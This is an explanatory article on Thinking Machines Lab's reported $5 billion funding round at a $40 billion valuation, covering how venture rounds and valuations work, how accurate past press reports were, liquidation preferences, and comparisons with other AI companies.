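# The $5 billion Thinking Machines Lab funding round led by Accel (November 2026)

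## The company and how a funding round works

On 5 November 2026, Business Insider, citing sources, reported that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab was raising $5 billion in a round led by the venture capital firm Accel. The round reportedly valued the company at $40 billion before the new money. The company had launched publicly less than two years earlier.

Thinking Machines Lab, based in San Francisco, trains AI models and sells tools for adapting them. Its co-founder and chief executive, Mira Murati, is an engineer who worked at Tesla and at Leap Motion, an augmented-reality startup, before joining OpenAI in 2018. She became OpenAI's chief technology officer in May 2022 and oversaw its research, product and safety teams while it released ChatGPT and became the best-known company in the field. When OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Murati ran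 OpenAI for three days. She resigned in September 2024 and began hiring for her own company.

Most of her early recruits came from OpenAI, her former employer. Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*, a profile from an investment firm's research site, lists five co-founders who had joined her from OpenAI by January 2025. John Schulman had co-founded OpenAI and helped design ChatGPT. Barret Zoph had been a vice president of research in charge of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product. Lilian Weng had been a vice president working on safety, and Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz had been senior technical staff. When the company launched in February 2025, it had about 30 researchers, about 20 of them from OpenAI. Several of the co-founders have since left.

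### Aim and business

Thinking Machines Lab says on its website that it aims to make AI systems "more widely understood, customizable and generally capable". It makes three complaints about the field. Scientists' understanding of the most advanced systems lags behind their ability to build them, knowledge of how to train these systems is concentrated in a few laboratories, and customers find the finished systems hard to adapt to their own needs and values. The second and third complaints also form a business plan, since a company can charge for supplying what the big laboratories keep to themselves.

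The same statement promised models "at the frontier of capabilities" in science and programming. By July 2026, when the company released its first model, Inkling, its emphasis had changed. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company acknowledged that Inkling was not the strongest model available and presented it as one that customers could make their own. Axios described this as a bet, different from that of many AI laboratories, that businesses care less about having the smartest general-purpose model than about having one they can shape. Thinking Machines Lab's essay *The Future Worth Building Is Human* argues more broadly that most of today's AI is trained in a handful of places and then frozen, so it learns little from the people who use it.

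A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the program on text and other data. Most leading developers keep the weights on their own computers and charge customers to send the model questions. A model has open weights if the developer publishes them so that anyone can download and run it. Thinking Machines Lab published all 975 billion weights of its Inkling model (*Inkling*, 2026).

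Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a customer's own data or task. The customer supplies examples, or a rule for scoring answers. The model produces output, and the software calculates how to change each adjustable weight to bring that output closer to what the customer wants, then makes the change. This repeats until the results are good enough. The forecasting company Mantic is one such customer. Its researchers asked in Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* whether models fine-tuned for forecasting could improve on the off-the-shelf models that earlier forecasting systems used.

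Fine-tuning is an old technique, but it has been difficult, mostly for practical reasons. A business had to hire specialists, find scarce processors and deal with failures during long training runs. The company's paid service, Tinker, takes over that work, while customers keep control of their data and training method. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) argues that the market for customised models had been small because no good platform existed, not because the models had little value. The company has a commercial interest in that claim, and investors have to judge whether it is right. If most businesses are content to rent a strong general model, a better fine-tuning service will not change their minds.

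### How a private company sells shares

A funding round is a sale of new shares by a private company to a few chosen buyers, perhaps once a year. The company's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, where prices change throughout the trading day, so the company and the buyers agree on a price for each round. The first large round is called the seed round, and later ones are usually named by letter, such as Series A and Series B.

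A round starts with talks, in which the founders meet investors, show them the product and any accounts, and suggest an amount and a valuation. Nobody has committed yet, and both figures can change a lot. Many press reports about funding rounds come from this stage, because many people have heard the figures and some talk to reporters. In September 2026, for example, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* described Accel as in talks to lead a round of at least $1 billion. Two months later, Business Insider reported a figure of $5 billion.

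Next, one investor makes a written offer, called a term sheet. This lead investor negotiates the price and terms of the round, which the others then usually accept. Andreessen Horowitz, a large Californian venture capital firm, led Thinking Machines Lab's seed round. The term sheet sets out how much money the company will raise, at what valuation, and which rights come with the shares, such as a seat on the board or a claim to be repaid before the founders if the company is sold cheaply. Most of it is not binding. The usual exceptions are a promise of confidentiality and a promise by the company not to take the offer to other investors for some weeks.

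Lawyers then turn the term sheet into contracts while the lead investor checks the company's claims about its accounts, who owns its technology and whether anyone is suing it. The round closes when the parties have signed, the investors have paid and the company has issued the shares. Until then, an investor may still drop out or ask for a lower price. Large rounds sometimes close in parts, with one group of investors paying first and others joining later on the same terms, so a company can have some of the money while still raising the rest.

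The announcement comes last, and a private company does not have to make one. It may wait weeks for a convenient date, or let the news leak and never comment.

The valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. Suppose a company has one billion shares, and the lead investor agrees to pay $10 for each new one. At that price the existing shares come to $10 billion, which is the pre-money valuation, the value put on a company before the new investment is added. The investors then buy 200 million new shares for $2 billion. The company now has 1.2 billion shares at $10 each, so its post-money valuation, the pre-money valuation plus the new money, is $12 billion. The new investors' stake is the money they put in divided by the post-money valuation. In this example they own 2/12 of the company, or about 17%. The existing owners have sold nothing, but their stake has fallen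 from 100% to about 83%.

The share counts in that example are invented, but the dollar amounts are those of Thinking Machines Lab's seed round. For the round that Business Insider reported in November 2026, the pre-money valuation is $40 billion, and the post-money valuation would be $45 billion if the company raises the full $5 billion. Journalists often give "a valuation" without saying which of the two they mean, and in a round this large the two differ by billions of dollars.

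### The seed round of July 2025

About a week after Thinking Machines Lab launched, Business Insider reported in *Mira Murati's new AI startup* that the company was seeking $1 billion at a valuation of roughly $9 billion, but warned that details could change. On 10 April 2025, Business Insider reported that Murati had doubled the target to $2 billion. Most seed rounds raise a few million dollars, and the next day Fortune questioned in *The oxymoron of Mira Murati's reported $2 billion seed round* (2025) whether a round of that size could be called a seed.

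Murati negotiated hard over control as well as price. Palazzolo and Mascarenhas reported in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* that she was telling potential investors the company was close to raising $2 billion at a $10 billion valuation. They noted that founders of sought-after startups often hold special shares with extra votes, but that her position might still be unusual. Her vote on the board is weighted to give her a majority, and the founding shareholders' votes count for 100 times those of ordinary shareholders, so investors have little say in how she runs the company.

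Bloomberg Law's *Murati's Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that by 23 June the company had raised close to $2 billion at a valuation of $10 billion "before the investment". A company spokesperson declined to comment, but on 15 July the company confirmed that it had raised $2 billion in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz. It also named as investors Accel, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the business-software company ServiceNow and the trading firm Jane Street. Bloomberg Law's sources had also mentioned Conviction Partners, another venture capital firm. The government of Albania, where Murati was born, had to amend its budget to invest $10 million, which bought about 0.08 per cent of the company at the round's price.

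The $12 billion valuation that the company gave in July 2025 was probably a post-money figure, combining a $10 billion pre-money valuation with $2 billion of new money. PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation*, which relays reporting by The Information, gives $10 billion as the valuation before the July 2025 investment. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati, raises $2B* (2025) wrote that the figure had "shot up" from the $10 billion under discussion earlier, but the price had probably not changed. The $40 billion valuation of November 2026 is also pre-money, so comparing it with $12 billion instead of $10 billion would understate the rise.

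It was harder to say what the investors had bought. Aditya Soni, reporting the announcement for Reuters, noted that the company had no revenue or products. Murati promised a first product within a couple of months, with a substantial open-source part, but gave few other details. Two weeks later, *Mira Murati's record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible* (Hinchliffe, 2025) still relied on an unnamed source for what the company was making. The source described powerful systems that would take on climate change and disease, which is very different from a fine-tuning service for businesses. Hinchliffe called the round the largest seed round ever and said it was so large because the company was entering late and needed computing power and skilled people to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had a head start of years.

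Strong investor demand for AI startups helped the company raise money at this valuation. Soni cited figures from the data firm PitchBook showing that funding for US startups rose by nearly 76% in the first half of 2025, to $162.8 billion, with AI companies accounting for about 64% of total deal value. Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, also led by former OpenAI staff, had already raised billions. Investors were therefore willing to back a team with Murati's and Schulman's records without financial results to support the price. They based the $10 billion valuation on their judgement of the people and of what AI companies in general might become. Because the company had no business to value in July 2025, that figure is an odd baseline for measuring its progress since.

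The company released its first product, Tinker, in October 2025 and Inkling nine months later. In March 2026, after the seed round, it announced that Nvidia had made "a significant investment" alongside a long-term agreement on computing hardware (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). The companies did not disclose the amount.

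## What was reported, and whether the round has closed

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the $5 billion round had closed. Outsiders know about it from reporters' accounts of private talks. According to those accounts, Thinking Machines Lab had tried and failed a year earlier to raise about the same amount at a higher valuation.

### The attempt at $50 billion

The company went back to investors in November 2025, weeks after releasing Tinker. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*, citing The Information, reported a target of up to $5 billion for research, hiring and computing power. A second source gave a valuation of at least $50 billion.

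Bloomberg News reported on the same talks on 13 November and described them as early. Some of its sources gave a valuation of about $50 billion, while others thought it could rise to $55 billion or $60 billion, according to *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines seeks $50 billion valuation in funding talks*, a LexisNexis copy of a Reuters story about Bloomberg's report. The company did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

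The $10 billion spread between sources suggests that no investor had yet agreed to a price. Once a lead investor has signed a term sheet, a round has a single price, and people close to it tend to repeat the same number. Sources who differ this widely are more likely describing what the company hopes to get, so the $50 billion was probably an asking price and is weak evidence of what anyone was willing to pay.

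The company still had no deal in January 2026, when Murati told staff at an all-hands meeting that she had fired Barret Zoph, her co-founder and chief technology officer. Woo and Palazzolo wrote in *Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation* that the timing "couldn't have been more awkward".

The talks ended without a deal. The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports* lists the departures among the reasons, but does not cite an investor who gave that explanation. Nobody announced the failure, and the date the talks ended is not public. That is normal, since a company gains nothing by publicising a failed round. Outsiders usually learn of it months later, when articles about the next round mention the old one in the past tense. Until then, they can't easily tell a collapsed round from one that lawyers are still completing.

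### September 2026: two versions of one story

On 3 September 2026, The Information reported that the company was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion. It attributed this to one person with knowledge of the fundraising. Accel, which had invested in the seed round, was in talks to lead this one.

The Information then updated its article. According to The Next Web, the later version put the amount at $5 billion to $6 billion and left the valuation at $40 billion or more. Nvidia would supply about half, or roughly $2.5 billion to $3 billion. The update seems to have come on the day of publication, because The Next Web says Tech Funding News's 4 September analysis appeared "a day after the update landed".

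Many outlets reported the old figure of $1 billion. TechCrunch published it on the afternoon of 3 September, before the change, and RuntimeWire carried it the same day. *Accel in talks to lead $1 billion funding round for Thinking Machines* (Sunil, 2026) repeated it on the evening of 4 September, when the new figure was already available, and so did PYMNTS. The news site Forkast gave the higher range on 5 September. A reader who compared a few articles that weekend would have found the outdated figure more often than the current one.

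The Information's own page may have contributed to this. Its headline mentioned only "billions", and the summary that search engines and social networks display with the link still gave "at least $1 billion". The full article is only for subscribers, so other writers would have had little else to rely on.

The first version of The Information's report said the round was at least $1 billion, which is consistent with $5 billion. Sunil's and PYMNTS's headlines also dropped "at least" and gave $1 billion as the size of the round. The Next Web calls the $1 billion figure wrong, which is a fair criticism of those headlines but a little harsh on the original sentence. Headlines also dropped "at least" from the valuation.

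Even readers who didn't know about the update had reason to doubt the lower figure. In March 2026, Thinking Machines Lab announced a plan to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, with the first due in early 2027. According to The Next Web, RuntimeWire pointed out that a billion dollars does not buy a gigawatt. This didn't prove the figure wrong, because AI companies often rent such capacity or borrow to pay for it, but the mismatch was a good reason to check the original article.

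Nvidia's part in the round is less clear than the total. The Next Web describes Nvidia's investment as about half of the $5 billion to $6 billion. Forkast wrote that Nvidia was "separately" in discussions to invest about $2.5 billion, which could mean an investment on top of the round. The Next Web's reading is more likely, since $2.5 billion is exactly half of the lower total and The Next Web explains its figures in more detail. It is also unclear when Nvidia was first mentioned. The Next Web presents Nvidia's name as part of the update, but PYMNTS, which gave the old total, already wrote that Nvidia had discussed taking part. Either The Information mentioned Nvidia in its first version or it changed the article more than once.

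### Where the September figures came from

Amir Efrati, one of The Information's reporters, said on X that the numbers came from Andreessen Horowitz, which led the seed round and had told its own investors what was happening. Reports of this kind seldom reveal their source. A venture capital firm's investors, called limited partners, are typically pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families. They supply most of the money the firm invests, and it reports to them on how its companies are doing.

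Andreessen Horowitz was well placed to know the proposed terms, because large existing shareholders usually have a right to information about the company and often a right to buy part of any new round, so they hear the terms early. The firm also had a legal reason to be careful, since US law forbids fund managers to mislead their investors. The figures therefore deserve more trust than a rumour from a rival or from a banker seeking business.

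Andreessen Horowitz also stood to benefit from the story. If new investors buy in at a $40 billion valuation, the shares it bought in July 2025 are worth more than three times as much on paper, and paper gains make it easier for a firm to raise its next fund. The firm had little reason to invent a figure that its investors could later check against the result, but it did have an incentive to tell them about promising talks early, when the talks could still fail.

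The information had also been relayed several times. The company or a prospective investor told Andreessen Horowitz, the firm told its limited partners, the news reached The Information, and other outlets rewrote The Information's article, some using a version it had already replaced. Qualifiers were most often lost along the way, as usually happens. The Next Web kept them and stressed that none of the deal was signed.

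Efrati commented that the price was lower than the company had wanted, though still high for such a young laboratory. This fits the failed attempt of the previous winter. It also makes the $40 billion figure more believable, because a company that wanted flattering publicity would have leaked a higher number.

### The November report

Business Insider reported a $5 billion round two months later, on 5 November, citing sources rather than a company announcement.

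A Chinese technology journalist, 孙 (2026), relayed the report the next day in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿*, keeping its caveats that the company is in talks over the money and that the valuation is proposed. The passage names Accel as the lead and no other participant in the new round. It mentions Nvidia only as an earlier investor, so the report, as relayed, neither confirms nor contradicts the September claim that Nvidia would supply half. It also gives no expected closing date or comment from the company.

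The terms reported in November, $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation, are at the bottom of the ranges reported in September, which were $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion. Two months of negotiation may have settled the terms at their lower ends, or Business Insider's sources may have used round numbers. If the terms had been settled, the round would have moved from early talks towards a signed term sheet, but no public information confirms that it had.

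On the same day, the company announced a new model called Inkling 2 Small. Many articles therefore combined the company's own announcement with news of the funding round, which a reporter had heard from unnamed people.

Within hours, some summaries no longer made that distinction. DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, a Chinese news brief, stated that Thinking Machines Lab had "announced" the start of a new funding round with a target of $5 billion, then described the release of the model in the same paragraph. According to a note underneath, AI generated the text, which is for reference only. The software had probably confused the company's announcement of the model with the news of the funding. The headline went further, since its plain meaning is that the company raises $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion.

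Human editors can produce a similar effect with less obvious changes. In *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, written for a Russian business site, Стаценко was careful to say in the headline that the startup was preparing to raise $5 billion and that its valuation could reach $40 billion. The line directly below said that the company's value had more than tripled in a year, as if someone had already paid the new price. The title the site supplied to search engines said only that the startup had been valued at $40 billion, so someone who saw just the search result would have thought the deal was done.

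These later pages all rely on the Business Insider report, so they add no evidence for the deal.

### How well earlier reports held up

Reporters have covered the company's fundraising for almost two years, and the seed round is the best test of their accuracy because the company eventually confirmed it. Business Insider had two sources for its April 2025 report on the round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines reportedly raising $2B in funding* (2025). The amount and valuation those sources gave both proved right.

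| Date of report | Reported by | Terms | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Business Insider | $1 billion at about $9 billion | The company doubled its target |
| 10 April 2025 | Business Insider, relayed by SiliconANGLE | $2 billion at $10 billion or more | The company confirmed $2 billion on 15 July |
| 23 June 2025 | Bloomberg Law | Close to $2 billion raised at $10 billion pre-money | The company confirmed the round 22 days later |
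| 13 November 2025 | Bloomberg News, relayed by LexisNexis | About $50 billion, perhaps up to $60 billion | No deal |
| 3 September 2026 | The Information, first version | At least $1 billion at $40 billion or more pre-money | The Information raised the amount to $5–6 billion |
| 5 November 2026 | Business Insider | $5 billion at $40 billion pre-money | No announcement by early December |

These outlets have been good at finding out what the company was asking for, although the amount was the least stable detail and rose both in early 2025 and in September 2026. Their reports have been a weaker guide to whether investors would agree. The November 2025 reports may have been accurate in every detail, yet the money did not arrive. One completed seed round and one failed attempt are too few to estimate the odds, but they show that a well-sourced report of talks can precede either outcome.

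The verbs used in news reports help indicate whether a round has closed. In June 2025 Bloomberg's sources said the company *had raised* close to $2 billion, whereas Business Insider had reported in April only that it *was raising* the money. Confirmation followed Bloomberg's report within about three weeks. For the present round, journalists citing their own sources have written only "in talks" and "raising". Stronger verbs have appeared only in summaries of their reports.

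Business Insider's report strengthens the case for the terms. Two months after The Information's report, it gave the same lead investor, a matching valuation and an amount within the earlier range. That is real corroboration if the two outlets had different sources, but they may not have. Perhaps only a few dozen people know the terms of such a round, and the same investor could have spoken to both. Even so, a reader can be fairly confident that Accel and the company were discussing about $5 billion at a valuation of about $40 billion, but much less confident that they had signed.

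### The position in early December 2026

By 5 December, a month after the Business Insider report, there was no sign of a statement from Thinking Machines Lab that it had received the money, a post from Accel about leading the round, a securities filing recording the sale, or a later news report that the round had closed.

The delay is not suspicious in itself. In 2025 the company took 96 days to confirm a $2 billion round after it was first reported. The present round was 93 days old on 5 December, counting from The Information's article of 3 September. The comparison is loose, since the new round is more than twice as large and may involve a big payment from one of the company's main suppliers. If Nvidia is buying as many shares as the September reports suggested, the parties may also have to notify the US antitrust authorities and wait, usually for 30 days, before completing that part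 of the sale. But the failed attempt had also looked like a round in progress from outside, and it was about two months old when Zoph left.

The round may also have closed, in whole or in part, without an announcement. As of early December, the company is best described as reportedly raising $5 billion. Calling it a $45 billion company would assume that the investors had paid in full.

A statement from the company would be the clearest evidence that the round has closed. Thinking Machines Lab announced Nvidia's investment this way in March 2026. The dated announcement on its website quoted Murati and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and described the investment as already made, so whether Nvidia invested has not been in dispute since. But it gave neither the amount nor the valuation. A similar statement about the new round would settle whether it had closed, though the only sources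 for the $40 billion valuation would still be unnamed.

Accel might announce the round first, since venture capital firms like to publicize the rounds they lead, often in an essay about why they admire the founder. A statement that Accel is "leading" the round would not show that it has closed, because a firm can say this once it has signed a term sheet, before it has paid.

Official filings are less ambiguous, though harder to read. An American company that sells shares privately usually does so under an exemption that requires it to file a short notice, Form D, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, within 15 days of the first sale. The notice is public online. It gives the date of the first sale, the total on offer and the amount sold so far, but not the valuation, so it would show whether the round had closed only in part. A missing Form D is weak evidence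 that no shares have been sold, because some companies file late and others use an exemption that requires no notice.

The price might appear in another document, the company's amended charter. Most American startups with venture capital backing register in Delaware, where a company normally has to amend its charter before it issues a new class of preferred shares. The amended charter usually states the original price of each new share. If Thinking Machines Lab files one, analysts can multiply that price by an estimate of the total number of shares and see whether the result is near $40 billion. The company would file the charter shortly before the closing, so the filing would show that the parties were ready to complete the deal, but confirming payment would require separate evidence.

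Nvidia's accounts could later help show whether the round has closed. As a listed company, Nvidia reports quarterly on its holdings in private companies, though it does not have to name them all. The accounts covering November and December 2026 will probably appear in February 2027. An investment of $2.5 billion or more might be large enough for Nvidia to name.

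## What a $40 billion valuation means

At a post-money valuation of $45 billion, investors who put in $5 billion would own 11.1% of Thinking Machines Lab. If they put in $6 billion, the top of the range The Next Web gave in September, the post-money valuation would be $46 billion and their stake would be 13.0%. A shareholder who owned 1% of the company before a $5 billion round would own 0.89% after it.

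### How far the price has risen

News reports measure the rise in valuation since the seed round in two ways. The Next Web says the new $40 billion valuation is more than three times the seed valuation, because it divides by the old post-money valuation of $12 billion, which gives 3.33. PYMNTS calls the increase fourfold because it divides by the old pre-money valuation of $10 billion.

The fourfold figure compares pre-money valuations, so it correctly measures how much more investors think the company is worth just before this round than just before the last one. But $2 billion of that increase is cash that the seed investors paid in, so it is not a gain for anyone.

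In the earlier example with an invented share count, the company had 1.2 billion shares at $10 each after the seed round. A pre-money valuation of $40 billion covers those same shares, so each is now worth $33.33, or 3.33 times what the seed investors paid. Because the old post-money valuation and the new pre-money valuation cover the same shares, dividing the new one by the old gives the rise in the share price. On paper, Albania's $10 million would have become about $33 million.

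This works exactly only if the company issued no shares between the two rounds, and it probably issued some, so an outsider can say only that the share price rose to about three times its earlier level. Nvidia invested in March 2026, and any shares it received count towards the $40 billion but not the $12 billion. If the company had issued another 120 million shares by now, each share would be worth $30.30, or 3.03 times the earlier price. New shares for staff have the same effect, unless they came from a reserve that the $12 billion already included. But departing founders often have to give up shares they have not yet earned, and cancelling those would raise the price of the rest.

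### Who gets paid first

The $40 billion figure is the price paid per share for a fairly small number of new shares, multiplied by the total number of shares. Nobody has offered that much for the whole company. A post-money valuation also includes the cash just raised, so a buyer who paid $45 billion the day after closing would get $5 billion in cash along with the business.

The multiplication also treats all the shares as equally valuable, which they seldom are. Venture capital investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that the common shares of founders and employees lack. The most important is usually the liquidation preference, the right to be paid before common shareholders if the company is sold or shuts down.

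Under the standard version, preferred shareholders choose between two payments. They can take back what they invested, or they can convert their shares into common ones and take their percentage of the sale price. If they invested I at a post-money valuation of P, and the company sells for X, their payout is:

max { (I/P) × X, min(I, X) }

The second term is there because investors cannot get back more than the sale price. For this round, I is $5 billion and P is $45 billion. If the new shares rank ahead of all others, the payouts are as follows.

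| Sale price | New investors receive | Their part of the proceeds | Everyone else receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $3 billion | 100% | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $5 billion | 50% | $5 billion |
| $25 billion | $5 billion | 20% | $20 billion |
| $45 billion | $5 billion | 11.1% | $40 billion |
| $90 billion | $10 billion | 11.1% | $80 billion |

If the company sold for $10 billion, an ordinary 11.1% stake would bring in about $1.1 billion. With the preference, the new investors would get their $5 billion back. They would lose money only if the price fell below $5 billion, almost 90% below the post-money valuation.

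The other shareholders bear the loss, and employees bear more of it than the table shows. If the seed investors have the same right over their $2 billion, they would take that amount in the $10 billion sale, leaving $3 billion for founders and staff. In the invented example, founders and staff own one billion shares, about 74% of the total, so they would receive $3 a share, less than a tenth of the $33.33 implied by the headline valuation. This calculation leaves out whatever Nvidia is owed for its March investment.

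The terms of the new round are not public, but the shares very likely carry this preference. Cooley's *Q3 2026 Venture Financing Report* (2026) covers 162 financings the law firm handled between July and September. In 97.5% of them, investors had a right to get back exactly what they put in, known as a 1x preference. In 98.1%, the preferred shares were non-participating, meaning holders had to choose between the two payments. Holders of participating shares collect both, so in the $10 billion sale they would take $5 billion and then 11.1% of the remaining $5 billion, for a total of about $5.6 billion.

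Cooley's clients are mostly much smaller companies. The 162 deals raised $10.7 billion, an average of $66 million each, so the $5 billion Thinking Machines Lab round would be almost half as large as all of them together. Investors investing that much may negotiate unusual terms. They may have asked for more financial protection in return for accepting Murati's voting control, or she may have been in a strong enough position to refuse that too.

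### How much the terms can matter

In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) tried to measure how far such terms inflate the headline valuations of 135 American "unicorns", private companies backed by venture capital with reported valuations above $1 billion. Lawyers and law students read the companies' charters and recorded the rights attached to each class of shares. The average company had eight classes.

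The calculation works backwards from the newest share price. Gornall and Strebulaev know what the latest investors paid, and they look for the total company value that would make those investors' shares worth exactly that much. They assume that the company's value moves at random, with very large swings (a volatility of 90% a year), until the company lists on a stock exchange, finds a buyer or fails. On average this takes four years. The contracts determine what the newest investors would receive in each case. In symbols, the model solves

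I = E[ e^(−rT) f(X(T)) ]

where I is the amount invested, T the time until the end, r the interest rate on a safe investment, X(T) the company's value at that time and f the payout rule in the contract. E means the average over all the possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities that financial models use for pricing options. If that average comes out higher than I, the assumed starting value was too high, and the calculation starts again with a lower one.

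Gornall and Strebulaev found that the headline post-money valuations were on average 48% above the fair values this method produced. For 14 companies the gap was more than 100%. Common shares were worth much less than the newest preferred shares, so valuing them at the newest price overvalued them by 56% on average. After the correction, 65 of the 135 companies fell below $1 billion.

Even ordinary terms can put a company's headline valuation above its fair value. In an example from the 2017 working-paper version, Gornall and Strebulaev take a company that raises $100 million at a $1 billion post-money valuation, with a 1x preference and no special protections. Its fair value is $771 million, which makes the headline figure 30% too high. Headline valuations normally include shares set aside for future employees but not yet issued, and excluding them reduces the gap to 23%. A larger round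 also narrows the gap, to 14% for a $400 million investment at the same valuation, because the investors' money then makes up more of the company's value.

The 30% discount in that example does not carry over directly to Thinking Machines Lab, even though the new investors would own a similar share, 11.1% compared with 10%. Very valuable companies are more likely to go public than to be sold, and preferred shares normally convert to common shares when a company lists, which ends the preference. Uber is the better guide in the sample because its valuation was also in the tens of billions. The researchers estimate that Uber was overvalued by only 12%, but that the figure would have been 52% if its latest investors could also have blocked a listing at a low price. Applied to $45 billion, those percentages would give fair values of about $40 billion and $30 billion. That one clause could therefore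 change the fair value by about $10 billion, and outsiders do not know whether the Thinking Machines Lab contract will contain it.

Such a clause took effect at the payments company Square. In October 2014 Square sold shares at $15.46, for a post-money valuation of $6 billion, and promised the buyers at least $18.56 a share if it listed. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that the company was worth $2.2 billion at the time. Square listed 13 months later at $9 a share, which valued it at $2.66 billion excluding the money raised in the listing, so it had to give the 2014 investors an extra $93 million of shares.

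Generous terms for investors can even hide a fall in a company's value. When SpaceX raised money in August 2008, after several failed launches, its post-money valuation rose 36%. But the new investors had a right to twice their money back before anyone else was paid, and the researchers estimate that the company's fair value had fallen by 67%. They don't accuse SpaceX of manipulating the figure, and the financial crisis may explain the terms. Still, a company that badly wants a high headline valuation can often get one by offering investors better terms. Thinking Machines Lab wanted a $50 billion valuation in 2025 and now appears to have accepted less, which is weak evidence that it has not done this.

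In the working paper, more overvalued companies also tended to do worse later. Of the 44 that had since gone public, been acquired or closed, the worst-performing fifth had been overvalued by an average of 79%, compared with 43% for the most successful fifth. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that struggling companies offer investors better terms.

The working paper's main estimate of the median gap is 37%, but the figure ranged from 23% to 48% when the researchers changed their assumptions about how companies go public or find buyers. More importantly, "fair value" here assumes that the newest investors paid the right price for their own shares. If enthusiasm for AI is making investors overpay in general, the corrected values will be too high as well.

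A headline valuation can also mislead because investors in the same round do not always pay the same price. Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream* describes how Starcloud, a startup that plans data centres in space, announced that it had raised $170 million at a $1.1 billion valuation. According to two of Newcomer's sources, the venture capital firm Benchmark had led the first part of the round at a $250 million valuation, days before the other investors paid more than four times as much. A lawyer's article on these deals, Foley & Lardner's *The Art of the Two-Step*, compares them to selling one house to two buyers in an afternoon. The reports about Thinking Machines Lab give a single valuation of $40 billion, but do not say whether every investor will invest at that valuation.

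### What other AI companies fetched in 2026

Comparisons with other rounds can show whether a $40 billion valuation is unusual, but not whether it is right. It looks expensive next to companies with large revenues. According to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), OpenAI's investors wired the company $11 billion on 6 November, the day after Business Insider's report on Thinking Machines Lab. OpenAI had about $50 billion of annualised revenue, so its $1.25 trillion valuation is about 25 times revenue. But the two have little in common as investments, because a company with $50 billion of revenue cannot easily grow tenfold. A small company might, and investors normally accept a higher multiple for that chance.

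Modal, a cloud company for AI developers, is closer in size and has the same lead investor. In October Accel led a $750 million investment in Modal at a valuation of $15.75 billion (Stanciuc, *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn*, 2026). Modal's annualised revenue is above $1 billion, so its valuation is less than 16 times that. At the same multiple, Thinking Machines Lab would need about $2.5 billion of annualised revenue to be worth $40 billion, and no published estimate comes near that. The Next Web estimates that Thinking Machines Lab's valuation is between 80 and 400 times its revenue.

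Accel was willing to pay about 16 times revenue for Modal while discussing at least five times that multiple for Thinking Machines Lab. It presumably expects Thinking Machines Lab to grow faster, or puts a high value on its models and researchers. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, but it makes it hard to argue that the $40 billion valuation is based mainly on current sales.

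Fireworks is probably the closest comparison by product, because it also runs and fine-tunes open-weight models for businesses. It raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of $17.5 billion, according to Law360's *Fireworks' Valuation Booms To $17.5B After Funding Round*. Investors would be valuing Thinking Machines Lab at more than twice that. They might value it more highly because it trains large models of its own, or because of Murati's reputation, but that is guesswork without comparable accounts for the two companies.

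The closest valuation is that of Cognition, which makes the AI programming tool Devin. Investors valued the company at $48 billion in September. *Cognition weighs new funding round at a $70bn to $80bn valuation* (Dina, 2026), citing Business Insider, reported that by the end of October it was considering a round at $70 billion to $80 billion. So $40 billion is not extraordinary for a young AI company in late 2026. The higher figure is weaker evidence than the September valuation, since a company that is "seriously considering" a round has not yet found investors to pay that price.

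The $40 billion valuation looks less strange beside those of AI companies with nothing to sell. Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory founded in late 2025 to train AI with less data and computing power, raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation in October, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026). It has a couple of dozen staff and no product or revenue, according to *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026). Safe Superintelligence, which has released no product since its launch in 2024, has a reported valuation of $32 billion, according to the same article. Another new laboratory, Mirendil, announced a $1 billion round in November without disclosing a valuation or any revenue. Reports in September had put the valuation under discussion at $5 billion, according to *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026).

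These prices show that investors will pay billions for a research team alone, so a high revenue multiple does not prove that they have misjudged Thinking Machines Lab's sales. They may be paying mostly for something else. Subtracting Safe Superintelligence's $32 billion valuation from Thinking Machines Lab's $40 billion does not establish that the business accounts for only $8 billion, because the two teams have different people and plans, and the price of a company with no revenue is itself a guess.

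The valuation also rose at a fairly ordinary pace for the year. The table compares headline valuations, which the sources do not always identify as pre-money or post-money.

| Company | Earlier valuation | Later valuation | Time between | Increase | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | $12 billion | $40 billion (reported talks) | 16 months | 3.3 times | The Next Web |
| Modal | $4.65 billion | $15.75 billion | 5 months | 3.4 times | Stanciuc |
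| Flapping Airplanes | $1.5 billion | $6 billion | 9 months | 4 times | Stanciuc, Rojas |
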